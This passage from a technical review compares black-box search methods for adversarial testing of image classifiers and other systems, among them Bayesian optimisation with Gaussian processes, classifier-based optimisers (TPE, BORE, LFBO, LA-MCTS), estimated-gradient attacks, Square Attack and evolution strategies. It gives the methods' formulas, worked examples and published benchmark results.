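At $z=0.6$, the covariance with the first observation is $e^{-2}=0.135$ and with the second $e^{-0.5}=0.607$. If $K$ were exactly the identity, the mean would be $0.135\times0+0.607\times1=0.607$ and the variance $1-0.135^2-0.607^2=0.614$. Including the covariance of 0.011 between the two observations changes these to 0.605 and 0.616, so the standard deviation is 0.78. At $z=0.5$, halfway between the observations, the mean is lower and the standard deviation is larger.

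An acquisition function combines the two numbers into one value, and the search queries the candidate with the highest value. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple $\kappa$ of the standard deviation to the mean. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the new score would exceed the best score so far, $h^*$, counting a worse score as zero:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(z)=\mu_n(z)+\kappa\,\sigma_n(z), \qquad \mathrm{EI}(z) = (\mu_n(z)-h^*)\,\Phi(u)+\sigma_n(z)\,\varphi(u), \qquad u=\frac{\mu_n(z)-h^*}{\sigma_n(z)}.$$

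Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. With $\kappa=2$ and $h^*=1$, the results are as follows.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z=0.6$ | 0.61 | 0.78 | 2.17 | 0.154 |
| $z=0.5$ | 0.32 | 0.89 | 2.10 | 0.114 |

Both rules favour 0.6, but the upper confidence bound favours it only narrowly. If $\kappa$ is above about 2.7, the larger uncertainty at 0.5 outweighs the lower mean, and the upper confidence bound favours 0.5 instead. A real search would maximise each rule over the whole range instead of comparing two points. Between 0 and 1, both rules would choose a point close to the right-hand edge, which is near the good observation and has no data beyond it.

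### Choosing an acquisition function

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, explain why a search needs to consider both the predicted mean and the uncertainty. Always querying the point with the highest mean is too greedy and tends to get the search stuck in a shallow local optimum, while always querying the most uncertain point explores the whole space, including regions with no prospect of a high score.

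The difficulty with the upper confidence bound is choosing $\kappa$. *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) gives a four-variable illustration in which the theoretically justified multiplier is about 10 at the 20th query and 13 at the 500th. With multipliers this large, the search in the example would move to 0.5 instead of 0.6. Stenger and colleagues warn that the theoretical values can cause too much exploration in practice, and most users fix a smaller number.

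Expected improvement has no such setting, and Frazier calls it the most common choice. Its derivation assumes that the search will make one more query and then return the best point it has queried. When more queries remain, expected improvement is no longer clearly optimal, but planning several queries ahead is so difficult that approximation errors often cancel the benefit.

Other rules score a query by what it would reveal about other points. The knowledge gradient measures the expected rise in the highest posterior mean anywhere in the space. Entropy search measures how much a query would reduce uncertainty about the location of the maximum, and max-value entropy search does the same for the maximum's value. Stenger and colleagues suggest max-value entropy search for noisy problems with few variables. They suggest a recent logarithmic form of expected improvement for problems with many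 variables and little noise, which is a better description of most image attacks.

None of these rules directly uses the fact that a tester needs only one success. An older rule, probability of improvement, can use it if the tester replaces the best score so far with the score needed for success. Suppose a score above 1.5 fools the model in the example. The chance of exceeding 1.5 is 13% at $z=0.6$ and 9% at $z=0.5$, so this rule also favours 0.6. It gives no extra credit for exceeding the threshold by a wide margin, which an adversarial test does not need.

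### Fitting the length scale

The example took the length scale as given, but a tester has to estimate it. The usual method is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the observed scores. With noise included in $K$, its logarithm is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top K^{-1}y \;-\; \tfrac12\log\det K \;-\; \tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term penalises kernels under which the observed scores are improbable. The second favours kernels with strong correlations, which can produce a narrower range of functions. Long length scales therefore do well if the data are smooth and badly if neighbouring scores differ sharply.

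With little data, the estimate of the length scale can be poor. In the two-point example, a length scale of 1 has 57% of the likelihood of a length scale of 0.2, which is weak evidence against it. Yet changing the length scale from 0.2 to 1 would reduce the standard deviation at $z=0.5$ from 0.89 to 0.06. The likelihood also keeps rising slightly as the length scale shrinks towards zero, and in that limit an observation gives no information about nearby points.

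Most current advice is to put a prior on the length scales as well and maximise the product of prior and likelihood (maximum a posteriori estimation). Shukla and colleagues do this, while Ru and colleagues maximise the likelihood alone. Frazier also describes a fully Bayesian version, which averages predictions over many plausible settings instead of choosing one. The prior matters most when each variable has its own length scale. On a grid of 588 variables, the optimiser would have to estimate 588 length scales from at most 200 queries. Stenger and colleagues report good results in high dimensions from priors that favour long length scales. Other remedies include additive kernels and trust regions.

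### Remaining uncertainty and the choice of model

A search that finds no adversarial input leaves the tester unsure whether the system is robust or the search was too weak. Random search and RACOS offer little help with this, but a Gaussian process estimates uncertainty across the whole search space, including regions the search never queried.

In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) use this uncertainty to test robot controllers in simulation. They write each safety requirement as a number that is positive when the controller is safe, then search for conditions that make it negative. They prove that if the lower confidence bound is positive under all conditions, then with a chosen high probability no counterexample exists. For an image classifier, the equivalent would be an upper confidence bound on the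 highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. If this bound were negative for every permitted perturbation, the search could stop and report robustness.

Related rules estimate how close the search has come to the best possible score. Wilson's rule, from *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (2024), ends the search when the best solution found is within a tolerance of the optimum with a stated probability under the model. Wang and colleagues derived a stricter rule from guarantees for the upper confidence bound and tested both rules on functions drawn from Gaussian processes, with a target success rate of 95%.

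When the search used the true kernel settings, the stricter rule always met the tolerance. But on the six-variable functions with less noise, it stopped after an average of 483 of the 512 permitted queries, although the searches had first come within the tolerance after about 10. Certifying a result therefore took about 50 times as many queries as finding it. A claim of robustness needs such certification, but an adversarial input does not, because the wrong answer already proves that the input works.

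When the search had to estimate the settings, success on six-variable functions fell to 72% at the lower noise level and 60% at the higher one. Success with Wilson's rule fell further, from 96% to 20% at the lower level and from 92% to 18% at the higher. The functions still came from a Gaussian process, so most of this loss must come from errors in the estimated settings. Testers should be cautious about a stated probability of robustness, because it depends on the fitted model and may be far from the true probability.

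Marginal likelihood can also help a tester choose between models. Ru and colleagues use it to select the size of the pixel grid for each image. They convert the already queried perturbations to each candidate grid, fit a Gaussian process to each version of the data, and keep the grid whose model has the highest marginal likelihood. This comparison balances fit against complexity and requires no further queries. But the grid whose model best explains the scores so far may not be the one that contains the strongest adversarial perturbation.

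### What the regret guarantees promise

Bayesian optimisation also has a well-developed theory, most of it about regret. The regret of a query is the highest possible score minus the score obtained. Cumulative regret is the sum over all $T$ queries, and simple regret is the regret of the best query. If the average regret per query tends to zero, the best score found must approach the maximum, because the best query is at least as good as the average one.

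A regret bound is useful for adversarial testing, even though the tester does not need the maximum, because it limits the number of queries a search needs to find an adversarial input, if one exists. Suppose the score is the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, and the best permitted perturbation scores 0.5. Once the simple regret falls below 0.5, the search has found an input with a positive score, which the model misclassifies. However, the published rates leave out constants that depend on the kernel and the dimension, so they do not give a specific number of queries.

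Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bounds of this kind for the upper confidence bound rule. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) improved them for noisy answers. Its bound on cumulative regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ after $T$ queries, so quadrupling $T$ roughly halves the bound on average regret. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$ and $d$ variables, the result requires $2\nu+d\le\nu^2$. With the usual $\nu=5/2$, this holds only for $d=1$. The squared exponential kernel has no such restriction, but the hidden constants still grow with dimension.

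A deterministic classifier is closer to the noise-free case, where convergence can be much faster. De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012) proved in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* that regret falls almost exponentially for a related algorithm, given certain conditions on the function. Iwazaki (2025) showed in *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* that, for the standard upper confidence bound rule with a Matérn kernel, simple regret falls in proportion to $T^{-\nu/d}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

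At that rate, halving the regret multiplies the number of queries by $2^{d/\nu}$. For $\nu=5/2$, the factor is 4 with 5 variables, 256 with 20, and $2^{235}$ with 588. A known lower bound has the same rate, so no algorithm, including RACOS, can do substantially better on the hardest functions of this smoothness. Searches in 588 dimensions succeed only when the loss is much easier to optimise than the worst case.

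The squared exponential kernel gives a faster rate, in which the exponent of the bound grows with $T^{1/(d+1)}$. In high dimensions this rate is no more useful, because with 588 variables $T^{1/(d+1)}$ rises only from 1 to 1.016 over the first 10,000 queries.

All of these results require an objective that suits the kernel. In the Bayesian version, the function is a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the search uses. In the other version, the function is fixed and has a bounded norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions built from weighted sums of copies of the kernel. The norm measures how rough a function is by the kernel's standard. Either way, the tester must know the kernel and its length scale in advance. In the noise-free paper, Iwazaki calls it hopeless to derive meaningful guarantees without further assumptions about the function.

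### Flat regions and jumps

Adversarial losses often break these assumptions. The log-probabilities of an ordinary neural network are continuous but can have kinks. An untargeted loss has another kink wherever the most probable wrong class changes. Tree ensembles and label-only feedback produce flat regions and jumps. A function with a kink or a jump lies outside the function spaces of the squared exponential and Matérn-5/2 kernels, so the guarantees do not apply to it.

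Flat regions give the model little information. If every answer so far is the same and the prior mean equals that value, the predicted mean is the same everywhere. Both the upper confidence bound and expected improvement then select the point with the largest standard deviation, so the search spreads its queries evenly until one returns a different answer. This is sensible with two variables but almost useless with hundreds. Classification-based search has the same problem.

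Jumps in the score cause the model to make wrong predictions. Suppose the true score is 0 up to $z=0.5$ and 1 beyond it, and the search has queried 0.45 and 0.55. With the kernel from the example, the model fits a steep slope between these points and predicts a score of 1.57 at $z=0.65$, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The true score of 1 is almost two standard deviations lower. The search would probably query that point next and correct the error, but jumps elsewhere would produce similar errors. RACOS is less vulnerable because it does not extrapolate from differences between scores.

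Ghosh and colleagues show that even a kink can cause failure. They minimised the larger of $\sin w+0.65$ and $\cos w+0.65$ for $w$ between 0 and 10, where a negative value counts as a counterexample. Both curves are smooth, but the minimum lies at a kink where they cross. Each of the 15 runs started from five random points and lasted 50 iterations. A single Gaussian process for the whole function needed more than 35 iterations to converge and missed the minimum in 5 runs. The true function lay partly outside the model's 95% interval, so the uncertainty estimate was wrong as well as the prediction.

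This is a poor result for a small problem. The negative region covers about 1.6% of the range, so at least one of 55 uniformly random points would land in it about 58% of the time. Finding the exact minimum is harder than hitting the region, but the single model's success rate of 67% is only a small advantage. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill, with five uncertain quantities and 200 queries, the single model found fewer counterexamples than random sampling for one of the two controllers. Its worst counterexample was still far more severe on average, at −0.39 compared with −0.04 for random sampling.

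Defenders of Bayesian optimisation reply that the fault lies in what the tester chose to model. Ghosh and colleagues fitted separate Gaussian processes to the sine and the cosine, and took the maximum only when calculating the confidence bound. This version converged in about five iterations in all 15 runs. On the simulated car, modelling the safety conditions separately produced many more counterexamples than either alternative, and the worst counterexample averaged −0.54. Ru and colleagues use their log-probability score for the same reason.

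With score feedback, a tester could extend this idea to untargeted attacks by modelling each class's log-probability and taking the largest value among the wrong classes. This is practical for ten classes but less so for a thousand. It does not help with label-only feedback or tree ensembles, because neither has smooth parts to model.

Another defence is to relax the model. Stenger and colleagues suggest treating small, repeatable irregularities as noise, so that the model follows the overall trend instead of every step. The acquisition function then has to avoid repeating queries, because a deterministic system would return the same result. They also mention kernels whose behaviour varies across the space, and random forests in place of Gaussian processes. Forests can represent steps directly and handle categorical variables without modification, but they lack the convenient formulas and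 most of the theory that Gaussian processes have.

Wang and colleagues tested a milder error, in which the kernel assumed the wrong degree of smoothness, and their stopping rule still met its tolerance in all 200 runs. That test supports using a Matérn kernel on a function somewhat rougher than the kernel assumes, but not on one with large jumps. Testers can check the fit during the search by comparing each answer with the range the model predicted for it. If the answers often fall outside the 95% range, testers should stop relying on the model's uncertainty estimates.

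## Putting a classifier inside Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses a Gaussian process's predicted scores only to calculate an acquisition function. Several methods instead estimate this function directly by training a classifier on past candidates labelled good or bad. RACOS learns from the same kind of labels, so classification-based optimisers and Bayesian optimisation overlap. A classifier's output always lies between 0 and 1, so it also avoids the false slopes that a Gaussian process can extrapolate at a jump in the loss.

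### Separate densities for good and bad points

Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) in the 2011 paper *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* to tune neural networks, whose settings form a tree. For example, the size of the third layer matters only if the network has three layers. A Gaussian process models how the loss depends on the candidate, while TPE separately models where the good and bad candidates lie.

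The program sorts past results by loss and, in the published experiments, labels the best 15% good. It builds one probability density from the good points and another from the rest. For a continuous variable with a fixed range, each density is an equal mixture of a flat prior and Gaussian bumps centred on the past values. Each bump is as wide as the distance to the farther of its two neighbours, within limits. The program draws 100 candidates from the good density and queries the one with the highest ratio of the good density to the other.

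TPE's computing time per query grows linearly with the number of past results, while a Gaussian process's grows with the cube of that number. After 200 trials, TPE took about 10 seconds to propose a candidate and the Gaussian process took about 150. TPE remains a common choice in tuning software such as Optuna and Hyperopt, according to *A Tutorial of Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023).

### From the density ratio to a classifier

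Bergstra and colleagues derived the ratio from expected improvement. Let $y$ be the loss at candidate $z$, $c$ the threshold, and $\rho$ the share of past results at or below it. Since the search now minimises, the improvement is $c-y$ for a good result and zero for a bad one. Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathrm{EI}(z)=\int_{-\infty}^{c}(c-y)\,p(y\mid z)\,dy=\frac{1}{p(z)}\int_{-\infty}^{c}(c-y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(y)\,dy.$$

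TPE then makes a strong assumption, which is that $p(z\mid y)$ equals the same density $p_{\text{good}}(z)$ for every loss below the threshold. In other words, a good candidate's location says nothing about how good it is. The density therefore comes out of the integral and leaves a constant $K=\int_{-\infty}^{c}(c-y)\,p(y)\,dy$. Because $p(z)$ is a mixture of the two densities,

$$\mathrm{EI}(z)=K\,\frac{p_{\text{good}}(z)}{\rho\,p_{\text{good}}(z)+(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{bad}}(z)}=\frac{K}{\rho}\,\pi(z),$$

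where $\pi(z)$ is the probability that a candidate at $z$ is good. The last step is the contribution of Tiao, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *BORE* (Bayesian optimisation by density-ratio estimation). A classifier that outputs probabilities estimates $\pi(z)$ directly, so the search doesn't need to estimate either density.

Suppose a third of past results are good and the true densities at three candidates are as follows.

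| Candidate | Good density | Bad density | Ratio | Probability of being good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.80 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9.0 | 0.82 |

The ratio and the probability always rank candidates in the same order. Candidate R, in a region with few past queries, ranks first because its bad density is low. If TPE overestimated that density as 0.10, R's probability would fall to 0.31 and P would rank first. An error of 0.09 would hardly matter at P or Q. Tiao and colleagues list this sensitivity among TPE's weaknesses, along with the difficulty of choosing the widths of the bumps and poor performance in many dimensions. In a one-variable demonstration with 1,000 samples, the density estimates found the right peaks but made the good density slightly too wide, which moved the ratio's maximum far from its true position. Three kinds of classifier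 recovered the ratio well.

In each iteration, BORE labels the best third of past results good, trains a classifier on all past results, searches for the candidate with the highest predicted probability of being good, and tests that candidate on the system. If the classifier is a neural network, the search can follow its gradients even when the system under test provides none. Random forests and boosted trees handle discrete variables better, but their outputs are step functions, so BORE maximises them by random search or an evolutionary method.

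The main experiment used HPOBench, a benchmark for tuning a two-layer neural network. It lists the error for all 62,208 combinations of nine settings on each of four datasets. Tiao and colleagues ran each method 100 times and measured how far its best result was from the lowest error in the table. BORE with random forests or boosted trees beat random search, TPE, Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process and the other rivals on all four datasets. These versions came close to the minimum after 100 to 200 evaluations, in some cases more than 200 evaluations before any rival. BORE with a neural network was weaker and lost to TPE on one dataset.

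These settings mixed categories with ordered values, which suits trees. The Gaussian process was much harder to beat when the same group optimised the path of a miniature racing car, a smooth problem with about 20 variables or fewer. BORE's neural-network version matched or slightly exceeded the Gaussian process on two tracks. A tester therefore has more reason to try BORE when attacking a tree ensemble through a few variables than when attacking a smooth network.

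### Weighting good points by their improvement

The derivation's assumption is false in most searches, because good candidates near the optimum tend to be better than good candidates elsewhere. Without it, expected improvement at $z$ is the probability of a good result multiplied by the average improvement of good results there, and the classifier gives only the probability. Song, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved in *A General Recipe for Likelihood-free Bayesian Optimization* that, with unlimited data, the density ratio is equivalent to probability of improvement, not expected improvement.

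Their correction, likelihood-free Bayesian optimisation (LFBO), keeps the classifier but weights the good points. With $u=\max(c-y,0)$ as the improvement, it trains a classifier $C$ to maximise the average of

$$u\,\log C(z)+\log\bigl(1-C(z)\bigr)$$

over all past queries. If the average improvement at $z$ is $U$, the best output satisfies $U/C=1/(1-C)$, so $C/(1-C)=U$. The odds that the classifier assigns are then the expected improvement itself. In the cat picture example with a threshold of 0.5, candidates B and C have improvements of 0.42 and 1.60. BORE gives them equal weight, while LFBO gives C almost four times the weight of B.

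This recovers information that RACOS and BORE discard, but makes the search depend on the scale of the loss again, so minimising the logarithmic loss and maximising the target probability would give different weights. A tester who needs only one success may not need the correction, but still can't set the threshold at the success level from the start, because no past result would count as good.

Song and colleagues compared the methods on HPOBench and on a benchmark for designing network architectures, with 100 runs each. LFBO had the best result on every dataset except one, where SMAC, a method based on random forests, was slightly better. With the same type of classifier, LFBO beat BORE in all but one case. On two HPOBench problems, however, weighting points by the improvement raised to the power 1.5 worked better than expected improvement. Part of LFBO's advantage may therefore come simply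 from greater emphasis on the best points.

A Gaussian process measures how uncertain it is due to lack of data, but neither classifier does. Song and colleagues warn that their acquisition function can become overconfident and explore too little. Tiao and colleagues suggest averaging over many plausible classifiers, which would capture some of this uncertainty but require more computation.

### Splitting the space and searching inside

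*Learning Search Space Partition for Black-box Optimization using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Wang, Fonseca and Tian, 2020) presents LA-MCTS (latent action Monte Carlo tree search). The method uses a classifier to learn which part of the space is good, then runs another optimiser inside that part.

The search starts with the whole space as one region. When a region contains more samples than a set limit, the program groups them into two clusters by position and score. It then trains a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, to separate the clusters. The boundary splits the region into a good part and a bad part, and the program can split each of these again, forming a binary tree of regions.

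To choose a region, the program starts at the root and moves at each split to the part $j$ with the higher value of

$$\bar h_j+2C_p\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar h_j$ is the average score in that part, $n_j$ its number of samples, and $C_p$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose a region has 50 samples, 40 in a good part with an average score of 0.8 and 10 in a bad part with an average of 0.5. With $C_p=0.1$, the values are 0.89 and 0.68, so the search enters the good part. With $C_p=0.5$ they are 1.24 and 1.38, and it enters the bad part to check whether the classifier has misplaced something. Wang and colleagues recommend a $C_p$ between 1% and 10% of the highest score.

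Inside the chosen region, LA-MCTS usually runs TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches a small box (a trust region) around the best point. TuRBO continues until the box shrinks below a minimum size. LA-MCTS then uses all of TuRBO's results to help redraw the region boundaries.

In the main test, six simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo had to swim, hop or walk. Each candidate was a table of weights that turned the body's state into movements, and its score was the average reward over ten episodes. The humanoid, the hardest task, had 6,392 weights. LA-MCTS earned more reward than TuRBO alone, CMA-ES, random search and the other black-box methods tested on all six tasks. An early version of the paper gave LA-MCTS an unfair advantage on two tasks by starting it with all weights at zero. The corrected comparison gave every method the same start, and the ranking held.

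A comparison with methods that follow a gradient was less favourable. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to reach a reward threshold. Augmented random search (ARS) estimates its search direction from random changes to the weights, so it also needs only function values.

| Task | Threshold | LA-MCTS | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 126 | 427 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 2,913 | 1,973 |
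| Half-cheetah | 3,430 | 3,967 | 1,707 |
| Walker | 4,390 | not reached (best 3,523) | 24,000 |
| Ant | 3,580 | not reached (best 2,871) | 20,800 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | not reached (best 3,202) | 142,600 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of exploring large spaces. Splitting the space does not remove that difficulty, because every region keeps all the variables of the original problem, as *Adaptive Partitioning Schemes for Optimistic Optimization* (2026) points out. LA-MCTS and ARS also had different budgets, so the last three rows do not show how well LA-MCTS would have done with as many episodes as ARS.

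### What still separates these methods from RACOS

BORE and LFBO train the classifier as accurately as the data allow, then search for the input it scores highest. RACOS draws one sample from a deliberately crude random box, then discards the box. Given the same past results, BORE tends to propose candidates near one peak, while RACOS could propose any of a great many candidates. BORE can also change every variable at once, whereas RACOS with its published settings usually changes only one.

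Accuracy helps when there are enough data to determine the boundary, as there may be with nine settings and a few hundred evaluations, but 200 queries are too few for 588 variables. A flat boundary can perfectly separate 200 points in 588 dimensions under almost any labelling, even a random one. Many classifiers therefore fit the data equally well but disagree about the rest of the space, and the location of the peak depends largely on the classifier's default settings. RACOS has no better information, but it stays close to its best point, which limits the damage from a mistake.

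LA-MCTS is closer to RACOS, since it also samples from a region classified as good. Its boundaries need not be very accurate, because it redraws them and sometimes samples from the bad side, much as RACOS occasionally samples from the whole space. However, LA-MCTS fits its boundaries to the data, uses a probabilistic model inside them, and keeps a region for a whole run of TuRBO. A misplaced boundary can therefore waste many more queries than a misplaced box in RACOS.

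### Recent versions and adversarial use

Some newer methods sample from the region the classifier labels good instead of searching for the point it scores highest, which makes them more like RACOS. *Batch Bayesian optimisation via density-ratio estimation with guarantees* (2022) extends BORE this way to propose many candidates at once. Oliveira, Steinberg and Bonilla (2025), in *Generative Bayesian Optimization*, omit the classifier and train a generative model to produce candidates with probability proportional to their acquisition value.

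One test was to find the word "ALOHA" among 11.8 million five-letter strings, using the number of edits still needed as the loss. The search began with 64 strings at least four edits away and made ten rounds of eight queries. One version of the new method found the exact word, and the method ran about three times as fast as a rival that trains a classifier first. In tests on proteins, the rival was better at increasing stability, but most versions of the new method were far better at increasing exposed surface.

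*Bayesian Optimization in Linear Time* (2026) also splits the space, but unlike LA-MCTS, it never has to rebuild its binary tree of regions.

Adversarial uses are scarce. The BORE and LFBO papers test tuning, control and calibration problems, and no established attack on classifiers seems to use either method or TPE to search for the perturbation. The nearest application is *LAMBDA* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which adapts LA-MCTS to find the traffic situations in which an automated driving system gets into danger. The aim is to find all the dangerous regions, but on a two-variable test function with four of them, LA-MCTS got stuck in one. LAMBDA gives more weight to samples from thinly explored areas, and it covered nearly all four regions within 1,500 queries, compared with about 50,000 for random search. Testers need a correction of this kind if they want to list the ways a system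 can fail, but not if they need only a single failure.

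## The case for estimated gradients and plain random search

Classification-based search, Bayesian optimisation and their hybrids all use past queries to learn a model of the search space. A tester attacking an ordinary neural classifier with score feedback may not need such a model. The loss usually changes smoothly enough that a few queries around the current image show roughly which way it falls, so a search can follow this estimated slope much as it would a true gradient. Perturbations that fool an undefended network are also common, and a search can often find one by trying random changes and keeping those that help. *ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adds that gradient estimation is easy to implement, requiring only slight changes to standard gradient-based algorithms.

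### The cost of an estimated gradient

The simplest estimate changes one pixel value at a time. If $e_j$ is the perturbation that changes only value $j$, and $h$ is a small step, the central difference is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_j} \approx \frac{L(\delta+h e_j)-L(\delta-h e_j)}{2h}.$$

At two queries per pixel value, estimating one gradient for an ImageNet picture takes 536,406 queries. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that one evaluation of Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, takes tens of milliseconds on one GPU. Even at 10 milliseconds per query, one gradient would take about an hour and a half if the queries ran one after another, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradients.

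ZOO therefore estimates the slope for only one value, or a small batch of values, at a time and updates them before choosing others. It also searches a reduced space, refines that space in stages and tries important pixels first. These additions are necessary because 10,000 queries are enough to estimate only 5,000 slopes, less than 2% of the values in the image. On a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, 1,000 queries are enough for 500 slopes, which helps to explain why ZOO succeeded in only 1% of cases in Ru and colleagues' test.

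Natural evolution strategies change all the values at once, in random directions. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) and its successor, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), applied them to adversarial search. The method minimises the average loss of random candidates around the current perturbation, instead of the loss at one point. Let a candidate be $\theta=\delta+\sigma u$, where $u$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets how far the candidates spread. The gradient of the average loss is the average of $L(\theta)$ times the gradient of the log-density of $\theta$ with respect to $\delta$, and for a normal distribution the latter is $u/\sigma$. Pairing each of $m$ random directions with its opposite gives

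$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(\delta+\sigma u)] = \frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(\delta+\sigma u)\,u] \approx \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[L(\delta+\sigma u_i)-L(\delta-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i.$$

The gradient estimate weights each direction by how much the loss rises along it, so each pair of queries gives a little information about every pixel.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the loss is equally steep in every variable, and the search moves each variable by a fixed amount against its estimated slope, as attacks with a limit per pixel often do. On the 588-variable grid for CIFAR-10, 50 pairs of queries give coordinate sampling 50 correct signs and no information about the other 538 variables. One step then lowers the loss by about 9% as much as a step using the exact gradient. With random directions, the same number of queries gives a guess at all 588 signs, about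 61% of them correct, and one step lowers the loss by 23% as much. On the 268,203 values of an ImageNet picture, the figures are 0.02% for coordinates and 1.1% for random directions.

High dimensions remain difficult for random search. Kim, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *Curvature-Aware Derivative-Free Optimization*, point out that the number of queries needed for an accurate gradient grows at least in proportion to the number of variables, and that a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient. Their method uses three queries per step, however many variables there are. It queries the current point and one point on either side along a random direction, estimates the slope and curvature along that line, and uses the curvature to decide how far to move.

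In the analysis by Chen, Liu and colleagues, the search converges more slowly than with true gradients by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of variables. That factor is 24 for 588 variables and 518 for 268,203. For non-convex problems with limits on the variables, as in adversarial testing, they guarantee only that the search comes near a solution, and how near depends on the noise in the estimates. Averaging over more directions reduces the noise. But a tester can stop at the first success, which may come long before the search converges, so a poor gradient estimate is often enough.

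### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) builds on the observation that successful perturbations under a per-pixel limit usually change almost every value by the full $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It does not estimate a gradient.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and set each colour of each stripe to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
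2. Choose a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, pick $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random and apply it to the whole square.
3. Query the new image. Keep the change if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Return to step 2 until the model errs or the budget runs out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224 × 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and cover 5% of the picture, so three random signs set 7,500 values. After 8,000 queries, the squares are 3 pixels wide. The starting size is the method's only setting.

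Square changes are well suited to attacking convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small filters to every patch of the image. A filter responds most strongly to a change that covers its whole patch, and a square covers more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. If an attack changes 36 pixels and the filters are 3 × 3, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 whole patches, a 3 × 12 rectangle covers 10, and a 2 × 18 rectangle covers none.

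The published comparison used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, untargeted attacks, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a limit of 10,000 queries. Two of the competing methods estimate gradients. Bandits reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, and SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient component. Each table cell gives the average and median number of queries, followed by the failure rate.

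| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 / 218 / 3.4% | 727 / 136 / 1.4% | 394 / 36 / 2.0% |
| SignHunter | 471 / 95 / 1.0% | 129 / 39 / 0.1% | 95 / 43 / 0.3% |
| Square Attack | 197 / 24 / 0.3% | 73 / 11 / 0.0% | 31 / 1 / 0.0% |

The median of 1 on VGG-16 means the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures. The networks are now several generations old, but these figures show how little search an undefended classifier may need.

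With a limit on the total (Euclidean) size of the perturbation instead, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of the pictures on Inception v3, compared with 35.5% for SimBA-DCT. Square Attack used more queries on average (1,100 compared with 651), but it used fewer on the pictures that SimBA-DCT, Bandits and Square Attack all solved (352 compared with 647).

Most of the advantage comes from the choice of random changes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, with independent signs, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. The average was 153 with squares that had independent signs for each pixel, and 93 with rectangles that had one sign per colour. The search rule is simple, but the choice of random changes draws on a good deal of knowledge about convolutional networks. A classification-based or Bayesian method could use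 the same knowledge, so its defenders can fairly object to a comparison in which only random search uses it.

### Evolution strategies and linear models

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, applied general-purpose optimisers called evolution strategies to the same problem. They used tiling, which gives all pixels in a small square tile the same change. They wrote the perturbation as $\varepsilon\tanh(\tau)$, so the optimiser could vary $\tau$ freely without the perturbation exceeding the limit $\varepsilon$. In another version, the optimiser learned the probability that each tile takes $+\varepsilon$ instead of $-\varepsilon$.

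The simplest optimiser, called (1+1), keeps one candidate, adds a random change and accepts the result if it is no worse. It doubles the step size after a success and divides it by $2^{1/4}$ after a failure, so the step size stays level when one attempt in five succeeds. CMA-ES, which was also tested, learns which variables should change together. A diagonal version needs less computation because it learns only a step size for each variable. The tests used Inception v3 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, with 10,000 images for untargeted attacks and 1,000 for targeted ones. The Parsimonious attack in the table starts with $-\varepsilon$ everywhere and switches blocks of pixels to $+\varepsilon$ when that lowers the loss. All rows except Parsimonious use the finer tile setting.

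| Attack | Untargeted: success, average queries | Targeted: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 99.2%, 630 | 100%, 6,662 |
| (1+1) | 97.3%, 510 | 83.2%, 9,789 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, learned signs | 97.4%, 485 | 64.2%, 8,957 |
| Parsimonious | 98.4%, 702 | 100%, 7,184 |
| Bandits | 95.1%, 995 | 92.5%, 25,341 |

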